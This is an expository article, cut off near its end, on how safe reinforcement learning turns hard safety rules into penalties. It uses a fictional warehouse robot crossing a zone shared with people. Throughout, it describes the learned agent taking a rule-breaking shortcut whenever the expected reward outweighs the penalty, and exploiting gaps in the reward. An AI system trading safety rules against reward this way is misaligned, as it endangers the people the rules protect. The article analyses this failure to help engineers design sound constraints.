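# Turning hard safety rules into penalties in reinforcement learning, and keeping a record of it

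## Rules, rewards and penalties: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. Engineers have applied it to robots, games and the control of industrial processes. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field in which the program must also obey rules, such as a temperature limit in a plant or a ban on hitting people.

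Many of these rules start out as *hard constraints*, which must hold at every step of every run, however much reward is lost. A *soft constraint* is a rule that the program may break in return for a stated penalty, an amount subtracted from the reward. *Softening* means replacing a hard constraint with a penalty or with a limit on average violations. Researchers do this often because most learning methods work on averages and can handle a penalty or an average limit directly. A team can soften a rule in a line or two of code, but doing so changes what anyone can truthfully claim about the finished system. In a *softening record*, the team writes down which rule it softened, how and why it did so, and what replaces the lost guarantee.

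### How the learning works

The *agent* is the program that learns, and its *environment* is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the environment is in some *state* and the agent picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, which *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as a special numerical value that the agent tries to maximise over time. For a warehouse robot, the state might include its load and the positions of the robot and nearby people. The actions are steering and speed commands, and the reward could be a few points per delivery, minus a small amount for each second the delivery takes.

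A *policy* is the learned mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. The agent may not observe everything in its environment. A person standing behind a shelf, for example, is part of the state of the warehouse even if no camera picks them up. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a general set-up in which the environment sends the agent an observation, and the agent uses it to update an internal state. For simplicity, much of the theory assumes that the observation reveals the environment's whole state.

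The usual mathematical model is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

Many tasks consist of separate runs, or *episodes*, each with a start and an end. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards. A task without an end could accumulate an infinite sum, so *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) follows the common practice of discounting: the later a reward comes, the less it adds to the return. Because chance affects every run, the same policy can produce different returns. Training therefore aims to maximize the *expected return*, the average over all the runs the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability.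 The algorithms differ a great deal, but nearly all try actions, compare the results and shift the policy toward the actions that led to higher returns on average. A rare accident affects the expected return only in proportion to its probability times its size, and not at all if the reward function has no term for accidents.

### A robot, a crossing zone and a shortcut

The running example is a fictional warehouse robot that carries goods from the shelves to a packing station. There is a crossing zone between the two that people also walk through, and the rule is that the robot must never be in the zone while a person is there. The long way round avoids the zone. A shortcut through it earns 1 extra unit of reward per trip but breaks the rule on 1 trip in 2,000. Each trip is one episode.

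The *violation probability* of a policy is the chance that one run of it breaks the rule, under stated conditions. It is 0.0005 for a robot that always takes the shortcut and zero for one that always goes round. An agent that learns from reward alone will settle on the shortcut, because the expected return is 1 unit higher and nothing in the reward refers to people. At 100 trips a day, the robot then shares the zone with a person about once every 20 days. The 0.0005 figure applies to a particular amount of foot traffic, and a busier shift would raise it even if the policy stayed the same.

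### Adding a cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a second number to the model. Each step now yields a *cost* as well as a reward. The cost counts or grades violations, and the task is to maximise expected return while keeping expected total cost under a limit. For episodes of $H$ steps, *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the problem in this form:

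$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\Big] \le \kappa$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over runs of that policy, and $\kappa$ is the limit. Other versions discount both sums, or have several costs, each with its own limit.

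The natural cost for the warehouse rule is a count of violations. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways to express a safety constraint, one of which marks certain states as unsafe and assigns a cost of 1 to every step in such a state. A simpler option is to assign a cost of 1 to a trip that breaks the rule and 0 to a trip that doesn't. The expected cost per trip then equals the violation probability, which is 0.0005 for the shortcut. With a cost per step, the two can differ. If every violation lasted three steps, the expected cost would be 0.0015 while the violation probability stayed at 0.0005. The probability of any violation in a run is at most the expected number of violations in it, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use in their comparison.

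If $\kappa$ is 0.001, the policy that takes the shortcut on every trip is well within the limit and also earns the most, so it is the correct solution. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates the same point with a process whose temperature must stay under a maximum. The CMDP keeps the expected cost low over many episodes but does not prohibit individual violations.

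If the limit on the average cost is exactly zero, no trip that breaks the rule can have any chance of happening, because the cost here is never negative. Only the long way round meets that limit. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), most existing work sets a positive limit, and when required to have zero violations, existing methods either break the rule or achieve safety with extremely poor task performance. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) describes the CMDP as the relaxation solved by most online methods, which learn while interacting with the environment, and replaces it with a condition at every step. The CMDP is popular partly because it is mathematically convenient. Wachi and colleagues explain that expected cost has the same structure as expected return, so the same methods can work on both.

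### Encouraged, probable, guaranteed

People can mean quite different things when they call a learned policy safe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the research by the strength of the safety claim, into soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees.

With soft constraints, safety is part of the objective, so training encourages the agent to comply but leaves it free to try any action. The agent can behave dangerously while it learns, especially early on, and although it usually ends up with a safer policy, that policy has no formal guarantee. Krasowski and colleagues list several ways in which the result can still be bad. For example, a hand-written reward may overlook a detail that the agent then exploits, or the robot may meet situations in use that it never met in training. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges,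 Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, make the more basic objection that rewards and penalties permit trade-offs. The advantage of soft constraints is that they don't require a model of the robot or its surroundings. Krasowski and colleagues see high potential for them where unsafe actions do no major damage. They also place most safe reinforcement learning research in this group, which is a little uncomfortable because that research often cites driving and robots among people as its motivation.

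A probabilistic guarantee makes compliance likely and specifies how likely. The methods use an existing probabilistic model of the system or build one from data, and they occasionally allow unsafe actions. They suit cases where engineers cannot set firm limits on disturbances and measurement errors. For the robot, the guarantee might be that at most 1 trip in 1,000 breaks the rule, given last month's foot traffic. The shortcut meets that bound but would fail a bound of 1 in 10,000.

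A limit on the probability of violation can apply to each time step or to the whole run. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) has three safety levels that closely match this division, and it defines the middle one per step, so the constraint must hold with probability at least $p$ at each step. With $p$ = 0.999 and 100 independent steps, nearly 10% of runs could still contain a violation. The "joint" version in the survey by Wachi and colleagues limits the chance of any violation in the whole run. This is the stronger guarantee, and the one that fits the definition of violation probability above.

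A hard guarantee means that the rule holds at every step. Krasowski and colleagues call a method "provably safe" only if it achieves this during training as well as in operation. The guarantee depends on stated assumptions, in the form of a model that must cover all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, including disturbances and whatever the engineers don't know about it. Without such a model, provably safe methods do not apply. In the warehouse, the model would need at least a top walking speed for people and a maximum delay before the sensors detect them.

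Even that may not be enough to satisfy the rule as worded. Someone can step into the zone while the robot is halfway across, and then no action by the robot can prevent a violation. Krasowski and colleagues report that practitioners often weaken the specification here so that unavoidable violations caused by others do not count against the system. This may well be reasonable, but it changes the rule itself before any penalty is introduced.

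Both classifications rank the CMDP lowest. Brunke and colleagues put a limit on expected cost at the same level as an ordinary penalty, and Krasowski and colleagues class constrained reinforcement learning under soft constraints. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, describe the expected-cost limit as weaker than a condition on every time step and different from a bound on the probability of leaving the safe states. In the warehouse example, a cap on average cost also capped the probability of a violation, but that result depended on the choice of cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that an appropriate cost can make the average limit imply the probabilistic one, but adds that the two formulations are still not equivalent. The CMDP also ranks low because a limit in a training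 problem is an aim, which the trained policy may or may not meet.

### Writing the rule down

The warehouse rule has been a sentence in English up to now. Researchers who want a computer to check such a rule often write it in *linear temporal logic*, which adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The operator G ("globally") means "always": G φ is true if φ holds now and at every later step. The operator F means "eventually": F φ is true if φ holds now or at some later step. The standard pattern for a safety rule is

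$$\mathrm{G}\,\neg\,\text{unsafe}$$

or "always not unsafe", where ¬ is the sign for "not". *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has the same pattern with "collision" in place of "unsafe". For the robot, "unsafe" stands for "the robot is in the crossing zone and a person is in the crossing zone".

A robot that never leaves its charging dock satisfies this formula. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an example rule with both operators: eventually reach the goal, and always avoid hazards. A policy breaks this rule if it steps on a hazard even once, whether or not it later reaches the goal, or if it never reaches the goal. The paper's version of the logic is for runs of finite length, which suits a robot whose trips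 end.

"Always not" and "eventually" rules differ in when a failure can be detected. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) calls a formula a *safety formula* if every run that violates it has a "bad prefix", an opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the formula. For the robot, the bad prefix ends at the first step with robot and person in the zone together. A program that watches the run can therefore detect the violation as it happens. Shields, which block or replace actions before the robot carries them out, work with rules of this kind. A failure of an "eventually" rule cannot be detected until the trip is over, because a late delivery may still arrive.

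The formula is also only as reliable as its symbols. If "a person is in the zone" means in practice that the camera software detects a person there, then someone the software misses in poor light does not count as a violation. More generally, Marra and colleagues state that a guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the specification captures it faithfully and the system's computations are consistent with the meaning of the symbols.

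Taken alone, G ¬unsafe is true or false of a single run. To turn it into a requirement on a policy, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues put a probability threshold in front of it:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge \lambda}(\mathrm{G}\,\neg\,\text{unsafe})$$

A policy meets this requirement if its runs obey the formula with probability at least $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ = 1, the shortcut fails because the probability of breaking the rule must be zero. With $\lambda$ = 0.9995, a robot that takes the shortcut every time passes. The formula contains the word "always" in both cases, but a threshold below 1 allows some probability of breaking the rule.

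## How a logical rule is turned into a penalty

A learning algorithm can't do much with G ¬unsafe directly, because it needs a number at every step. Engineers get from the formula to that number through a series of small translations. The earliest are just bookkeeping. The later ones look like bookkeeping too, but they leave the agent training on something much weaker than "always not".

### From a formula to a price

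Turning a rule into a penalty starts with a checker, a program that reads a run step by step and reports any violation. The checker for the warehouse rule needs no memory, because the current positions of the robot and the people determine whether the rule is broken.

Other rules depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the robot must halt at a painted line before it enters the zone. At the moment of entry, its position and speed don't show whether it halted a few seconds ago. An *automaton* can keep track of this. It is a machine with a fixed set of internal states and a table that gives the next state for each input symbol. Here it needs three states: "not yet halted", "halted" and "rule broken". A stop at the line moves it from "not yet halted" to "halted", and entry without a stop moves it to "rule broken". Any formula in the finite-run logic that Ansarifard and colleagues use has an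 equivalent automaton, so this step preserves the rule's meaning.

The agent needs the same memory as the checker to tell a legal entry from an illegal one. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds the automaton's state to what the agent observes. On 9 of 12 simulated navigation tasks, agents with this extra input ended training with fewer violations than the ordinary version.

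Quint and colleagues then assign a cost to each automaton state, usually 1 for "rule broken" and 0 for everything else. This turns a true-or-false result into a number, which can be added, averaged and traded off. The designer also has to decide what happens after a violation. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) have the checker emit a fixed penalty at every remaining step of the run. If that penalty is 1 and a trip lasts 60 steps, a violation at step 10 gives a total penalty of 51, and one at step 50 gives 11, even though the formula is false for both trips. Quint and colleagues instead count separate violations in some of their experiments, which would give the two trips the same total.

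Next, the algorithm adds up the costs over the run. A total of 3 can mean three separate one-step violations or a single violation that lasted three steps. If the sum is discounted, timing also matters. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation at step 100 has 37% of the weight of one at the start.

The total for each run is then averaged over all runs, so runs without violations can offset a bad one. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, consider such averages typically insufficient for most engineering systems.

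The average cost needs a limit. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, a policy counts as safe if its cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25. Many other experiments use the same limit, some with episodes of 1,000 steps. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a policy in those longer experiments can break the rule in up to 2.5% of its steps, on average, and still count as safe.

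Finally, the algorithm folds the cost into the reward:

$$\hat r_t = r_t - \lambda\, c_t$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost takes away. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, calls it a learned price of constraint violation. With $\lambda$ = 1,000, the warehouse shortcut loses an average of 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5 units per trip. After this penalty, it still earns 0.5 more than the long route, so the agent takes it even though the original rule prohibited it. The agent also receives only the combined number, so it can't tell from a low reward whether the delivery was slow or a person was in the zone.

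### Scoring how nearly a rule is broken

A 0-or-1 cost gives the agent very little to learn from. On the shortcut, about 95% of 100-trip batches contain no violation. A trip that misses a person by 10 centimetres gets the same cost as one across an empty floor. Adalat and Belardinelli see this sparse feedback as an inherent problem of true-or-false scoring, and their remedy is a graded score that measures how far a run is from breaking the rule or how badly it breaks it.

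The usual method starts by scoring comparisons, so a condition that requires some quantity to be at least zero has that quantity as its score. "And" takes the minimum of the two scores, "or" takes the maximum, and "not" flips the sign. "Always" takes the minimum over the run, and "eventually" takes the maximum. Adalat and Belardinelli use the same scheme on a scale from 0 to 1.

For the warehouse rule, let $d_r$ be the robot's distance outside the zone, negative if it is inside, and let $d_p$ be the same for the nearest person. The rule requires at least one of them to be outside, so the score of a trip is

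$$\rho = \min_t \, \max\big(d_r(t),\, d_p(t)\big)$$

If a person is 1 metre inside the zone and the robot is 3 metres outside it, the score for that step is 3. If the robot is instead half a metre inside, the score is −0.5. The score for the whole trip is the lowest score of any step.

Qian and Mitsch, in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, use scores of this kind to train a simulated vehicle controller. They prove that a positive score means the condition holds and a negative score means it fails, while zero can be inconclusive. The size of the score, however, depends on choices that are not specified in the rule, such as units. A checker for a vehicle may combine a speed, a distance and an acceleration by taking their minimum, which depends on the units used for each.

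Qian and Mitsch deal with this by rescaling scores in ways that keep the sign. One of their examples, the "strong penalty", cubes every negative score, so a violation of 2 units gets a penalty of 8. Cubing shrinks the penalty for any violation smaller than 1 unit, although they present the function as a way to stress that violations are highly undesirable. The effect therefore depends on the choice of unit. A half-metre intrusion gets a penalty of 0.125 if distance is measured in metres and 125,000 if it is measured in centimetres.

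Graded scores can also make an agent too careful. A positive score is largest deep inside the safe region, so an agent that collects it as reward may stay there and get nothing done. Qian and Mitsch therefore offer a version that adds the safety score only when the rule fails, as a penalty.

Quint and colleagues take another route. They keep the 0-or-1 cost and add a surcharge for getting closer to a violation:

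$$c'_t = c(q_t) + \beta\big(\gamma\,\Phi(q_t) - \Phi(q_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $q_t$ is the automaton's state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\beta$ sets the size of the surcharge, and $\Phi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the expected time to the next violation shrinks. The surcharge raises the agent's penalty when it moves toward a violation and lowers it when it backs away. They chose this form so that the surcharge would not change which policy is best. In their experiments, the surcharge improved the return for a given cost only when the penalty was small. Adalat and Belardinelli report that their graded checkers did at least as well as true-or-false ones at completing the task, and better in some environments.

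### One rule, two scores

A *differentiable logic* is a method for turning a logical formula into a score that is a smooth function of a neural network's outputs. Because the function is smooth, a training program can calculate how to change each of the network's weights to improve the score. The score can then be part of the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

Ansarifard and colleagues do this for policies that learn from recorded runs instead of live trial and error. During training, they sample runs from the model and pass them through a smoothed version of the automaton, which estimates the probability that the runs satisfy the formula. A higher probability gives a lower logic loss $L_\phi$. The total is

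$$L = \alpha L_\phi + (1-\alpha) L_{\mathcal D}$$

where $L_{\mathcal D}$ measures how poorly the model reproduces the recorded data. The rule again has an exchange rate, this time against fidelity to the data.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, use a similar sum for image classifiers. They weight the logic loss so that the gradients of both parts of the sum are about the same size. This is sensible for stable training, but the weight doesn't reflect how much the rule matters.

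The harder problem is what to do with "and". According to *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), DL2, an early differentiable logic, uses addition. Let A be the warehouse rule and B a speed limit, and suppose that the current policy violates A by 0.5 and B by 0.2. Then the losses are:

- A ∧ B: 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7
- A ∧ A ∧ B: 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2

The two formulas are logically equivalent, but the second puts twice as much weight on keeping the robot away from people. A repetition like A ∧ A can easily arise by accident when a specification merges two safety documents that state the same requirement in different words.

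Taking the larger of the violations instead of their sum fixes this, since both formulas then score 0.5. But the policy could then cut its speeding (B) from 0.2 to zero without changing the loss, so training doesn't push it to do so until A improves. The missing property is called *shadow-lifting*, which means that the score of a conjunction improves whenever any one of its parts does. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) points out that every logic that uses the minimum or maximum for "and" lacks it.

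Flinkow and colleagues cite a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no operation on two numbers can have shadow-lifting, give A ∧ A the same score as A, and give the same score however the terms are grouped, so every logic lacks at least one of these properties. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) shows that Gödel logic, which uses the minimum, keeps all the logical laws but lacks smoothness and shadow-lifting. In a logic based on signal temporal logic, a relative of the temporal logic used above, (A ∧ B) ∧ C can score differently from A ∧ (B ∧ C).

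Exact equalities cause a similar problem. An example is the rule "the lift is exactly level with the floor, and the robot is at least 1 metre from the edge". Once the lift is level, the equality holds with a margin of zero, so the minimum is zero even when the robot is far from the edge. Qian and Mitsch avoid this by scoring only the remaining condition once the equality holds.

These choices strongly affect the finished network. Flinkow and colleagues trained image classifiers on identical constraints with different logics, then checked them with a formal verification tool. For a constraint on related classes of clothing images, their own logic gave verified compliance on 97.4% of test instances, against 31.0% for DL2. For resistance to small changes in images of handwritten digits, even their logic reached only 46.0%, against at most 10.4% for DL2, with large variation between training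 runs, and the other logics stayed at zero. These are classifiers, not policies that act over time, but the results suggest that the formula alone doesn't determine what a system will learn.

### Ways to train with a cost

The simplest scheme is to choose $\lambda$ once and keep it fixed. *CRAX* includes this scheme as one of its comparison methods. However, a sensible value for one task can be useless for another. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained six simulated robots with a limit of 25% on average motor torque. The table shows the average torque, followed by the reward, for three of them.

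| Robot | $\lambda$ = 0.1 | $\lambda$ = 100 | adjusted $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24%, 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 13.87%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
| Humanoid | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 30.5%, 119.4 | 24.3%, 606.1 |

A penalty of 0.1 is too weak for the swimmer but so strong for the HalfCheetah that it learns almost nothing. The humanoid even ended up using more torque with the larger penalty than with the smaller one.

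The last column comes from their own method, RCPO, which adjusts $\lambda$ during training. It goes back to a standard technique in optimisation, which replaces the constrained problem with

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-\kappa\big)$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected cost and $\kappa$ the limit. The algorithm improves the policy for the current $\lambda$ and, more slowly, updates $\lambda$ itself:

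$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-\kappa)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls once the cost is below it. Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy within the limit, assuming, among other things, that training cannot get stuck at a policy that breaks the limit, which is a fairly strong assumption. In their experiments, three of the six robots finished slightly above the 25% limit.

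The warehouse shows why this can be slow. If the limit is 0.0001 violations per trip and the step size is 1,000, a robot that always uses the shortcut exceeds the limit by 0.0004, so each update raises the penalty per violation by 0.4 on average. The long way becomes the better choice only when the penalty reaches 2,000, after roughly 5,000 updates. The penalty also changes unevenly, since a batch of 100 trips with no violation lowers it by 0.1 and a batch with a single violation raises it by 9.9. Once the penalty passes 2,000, the robot switches to the long way, the measured violation rate drops to zero, and the penalty gradually falls until the shortcut is the better choice again.

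PPO-Lagrangian applies the same idea to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that keeps each policy update small. PPO works with *advantages*, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts the cost advantage, times $\lambda$, from the reward advantage:

$$A(s,a) = A_R(s,a) - \lambda\, A_C(s,a)$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes the popularity of the penalty approach partly to *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), and notes that the approach takes relatively small changes to existing code. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) observes that simple methods of this type matched or beat more sophisticated ones in earlier benchmarks.

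The main complaint has been oscillation, and much of the later work tries to reduce it. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel used control theory to explain that the ordinary update reacts only to the accumulated excess over the limit, so it responds late and then overshoots. They added terms for the current excess and its rate of change, as an industrial controller does. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also has the controller estimate disturbances and compensate for them, and it includes the earlier updates as special cases. Its evidence so far comes from simulation. *PPO-EAL* (2026) leaves the controller unchanged and adds a quadratic term for deviation from the limit. All these methods make the penalty weight settle faster without changing what it means.

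*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) has no long-running price. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) treats every update as a small constrained problem of its own. In the notation of a later paper, by Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the new policy must satisfy

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(\theta)\,A_C(s,a)\,\big] \le \kappa$$

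where $r(\theta)$ is the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The left side predicts the new policy's cost from data that the old policy collected. The prediction is only good for small changes, so CPO also limits how far the policy can move in one update, and within those bounds it picks the change that most improves the reward. The original paper gives a worst-case bound on the violation after each update. It also admits that the version with the full theoretical guarantee takes steps too small to be practical, so what people run is an approximation. Hazra and colleagues add that it is expensive to compute and that its approximation errors hurt performance.

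Their own method, IP3O, dates from 2025 and belongs to the family of barrier penalties. It minimises the ordinary PPO loss plus $\eta\, f(x)$, where $\eta$ is now a fixed penalty factor, $x$ is the estimated amount by which the cost exceeds its limit, and

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & x \ge 0\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & x<0\end{cases}$$

Above the limit, this is a linear penalty. Below it, $f$ is negative, so the policy earns a small bonus, never more than $\alpha$, for staying under. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the pressure to reduce cost is at full strength at the limit, 37% of that at half a unit below, and about 2% at two units below. The agent therefore has a reason to reduce cost before it crosses the limit, but little reason to stay far below it. Hazra and colleagues say that earlier barrier methods react only after a violation. That is fair for methods whose penalty is zero below the limit,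 but less so for logarithmic barriers, which grow as the cost approaches the limit from below. IP3O's solutions also match those of the original problem only when $\eta$ is large enough.

*Saute RL* (2022) changes the environment instead of the algorithm. It gives the agent an extra observation, the safety budget it has left:

$$z_t = b - \sum_{t'<t}\gamma^{t'} c_{t'}$$

Here $b$ is the budget for the run. Once the budget is used up, the method in theory assigns an infinite penalty. The agent can then adjust its behavior to how much of the budget it has used, and the requirement applies to each run rather than to an average. Setting $b$ to zero would nearly restore the original warehouse rule, though an algorithm limited to finite numbers can only approximate the infinite penalty. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), varies the starting budget during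 training to reduce violations while the agent learns.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires combine a running total of this kind with a multiplier. Their method outperformed all the methods they compared it with on 16 simulated navigation tasks. The policy takes the cost limit as an input, so an operator can change the limit after training, within the range the agent trained on. This is convenient for tuning, but it also lets someone loosen a safety limit without retraining the policy or changing its code.

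### Why engineers soften

The most basic reason is that a hard constraint may leave the robot with no permitted action, as when a person steps into the zone while the robot is already halfway across. A controller that looks for the best action satisfying all constraints will find none, and the program fails when people most need it to act sensibly. Kushwaha and Biron list this kind of infeasibility, along with deadlock, as an open problem for methods that filter actions through hard constraints.

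Control engineers have a standard fix called a *slack variable*. Suppose a controller wants to apply the input $u_{\text{want}}$ and must keep some function $g(x,u)$, which depends on the state $x$ and the input $u$, at or below zero. The relaxed problem is

$$\min_{u,\;\delta\ge 0}\; \|u-u_{\text{want}}\|^2 + p\,\delta^2 \quad \text{subject to}\quad g(x,u)\le \delta$$

The slack $\delta$ is the amount by which the controller may violate the constraint, and $p$ sets how heavily that violation is penalized. The problem always has a solution if $\delta$ can be large enough. Adding slack also softens the constraint, but at the level of a single control decision.

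Which constraint gets the slack matters a lot. Suppose the robot must go no faster than 0.5 metres per second near people, but must go at least 0.8 to clear a fire door before it closes. No speed satisfies both rules. With slack only on the fire-door rule, the robot goes at 0.5 and misses the door requirement by 0.3. With slack on both rules, penalized equally, and nothing else in the objective, it goes at 0.65 and breaks both. Giving the people rule nine times the penalty weight lowers the speed to 0.53, which is still over the limit. In the standard program that combines a stability condition with a safety condition, designers put the slack on stability and keep safety hard.

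Another reason to use a penalty is that hard guarantees need a model of the system. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that the model, the objective and the constraints may all be partly or wholly unknown. A penalty still works then because it only requires someone to notice violations after they happen.

Some rules are still easy to enforce. When Quint and colleagues set the limit to zero, they had the agent choose an action, ran the automaton one step ahead, and switched to the agent's next choice if the first would cause a violation. This always worked for rules about the actions themselves, such as a ban on jerking left and right repeatedly, because some permitted action always existed. It would not work for a heavy robot that needs two seconds to brake, because looking one step ahead would reveal the violation too late to prevent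 it.

A yes-or-no rule gives a sparse signal, which pushes engineers the same way. Quint and colleagues explain that a large penalty for rare violations doesn't necessarily help, because the agent may become needlessly cautious early in training and stop exploring.

Finally, two correct rules can conflict, as with the fire door. Qian and Mitsch give the example of a vehicle approaching a speed limit. Its model contains assumptions about braking force as well as the speed limit, and it is acceptable to cut into the braking margin to avoid speeding. A single weighted sum can express this priority only through the sizes of the weights. Qian and Mitsch note that, without rescaling, whether the goal reward or the safety penalty has more influence depends entirely on their relative magnitudes.

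### Ranking rules instead of pricing them

Instead of weighing rule violations against reward, a designer can rank the rules in order of priority. In a strict, or *lexicographic*, ranking, the designer compares two policies on the most important rule first, moves to the next rule only if they tie, and considers reward last. No gain on a lower-ranked item can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one, so the long way round beats the shortcut whether the shortcut earns 1 extra unit of reward or a million. In the fire-door example, putting people first limits the speed to 0.5 or less, and the door rule then selects 0.5.

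This is much closer to what people usually mean by "safety comes first". It is also easier to debate, because a safety officer can judge whether people should rank above fire doors, but probably not whether $\lambda$ should be 2,000 or 3,000.

But if the long way carries a risk of one in a billion and the charging dock carries none, a strict ranking keeps the robot in its dock forever. Exact ties also almost never occur when designers estimate violation rates from data, so the lower-ranked goals would hardly ever affect the choice of policy. Designers can address this by adding a tolerance, which treats two policies as tied if their violation rates are close enough. With a tolerance of 0.001, the shortcut ties with the long way, reward breaks the tie, and the robot is back in the crossing zone. The tolerance serves the same purpose as the limit in a constrained Markov decision process.

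Strict rankings are also hard to use in practice, because standard algorithms maximise one number, and in general no single number can represent a strict ranking over a continuous range of outcomes. Designers can instead work in stages, first finding the lowest achievable violation rate and then maximising reward among the policies that reach it. CRPO, one of the algorithms in *CRAX*, uses a milder version of this approach, without a multiplier. It takes a step to reduce cost whenever the estimated cost is over the threshold, and a step to increase reward otherwise. Higher reward can't offset a violation during a cost-reducing step, but the threshold is still a limit on average cost.

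## When a finite penalty is enough, and when it is not

The warehouse robot still takes the shortcut at a penalty of 1,000 units per violation. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a single-author working paper from May, derives a general condition for when a penalty fails in this way. The paper proposes enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, and Besanson uses the condition to argue that penalties can't replace such enforcement.

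### The break-even probability

In Besanson's example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one. With probability $1-p$, the risky action yields a gain $G$. With probability $p$, it breaks the rule, yields no gain and incurs a penalty $M$. Its average value is

$$(1-p)\,G - p\,M$$

An agent that maximises expected return takes the risky action whenever this is positive. Rearranging gives $G > p\,(G+M)$, so breaking the rule pays whenever

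$$p < \frac{G}{G+M}$$

In the warehouse, $G$ = 1 and $p$ = 0.0005. With $M$ = 1,000, the break-even probability is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, and the shortcut is well below it. Each trip through the zone is worth 0.9995 − 0.5 = 0.4995 on average. Over 10,000 such trips, or 100 days, the robot breaks the rule about 5 times, and the chance of no violation at all is under 1%. The robot stops only when $M$ is above 1,999. (The figure of 2,000 given earlier assumed that the robot keeps its gain on a trip that breaks the rule. In Besanson's version it doesn't.)

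The threshold depends on the value of a fast delivery and the amount of foot traffic, so a penalty that was large enough can become too small. Suppose the team has set $M$ to 5,000, which keeps the robot out of the zone. If a busy season makes a fast delivery worth 10 units instead of 1, the threshold rises to 19,990 and the shortcut again has the higher expected return. If a delivery is still worth 1 unit but a night shift has a tenth of the foot traffic, $p$ falls to 0.00005 and the threshold rises to 19,999. A robot trained on both shifts would then go round by day and cut through at night. The rule has no exception for quiet shifts, even though cutting through then may be sensible.

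Besanson correctly concludes that for any finite penalty there is a violation probability small enough to make the risky action the best choice, and presents this as a narrow claim that such cases exist. But Besanson fixes the penalty first and then looks for a situation where it fails, while an engineer usually starts with a particular warehouse and can then choose the penalty. Besanson also remarks that finite penalties are insufficient whenever a violation is rare and profitable. This is too strong, because the shortcut is a rare and profitable violation, and a penalty of 2,000 is enough to stop it.

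### Choosing the penalty second

Suppose that no forbidden route gains more than $G_{\max}$ per trip, and that every such route breaks the rule with probability at least $p_{\min}$. Then any penalty above

$$\frac{G_{\max}\,(1-p_{\min})}{p_{\min}}$$

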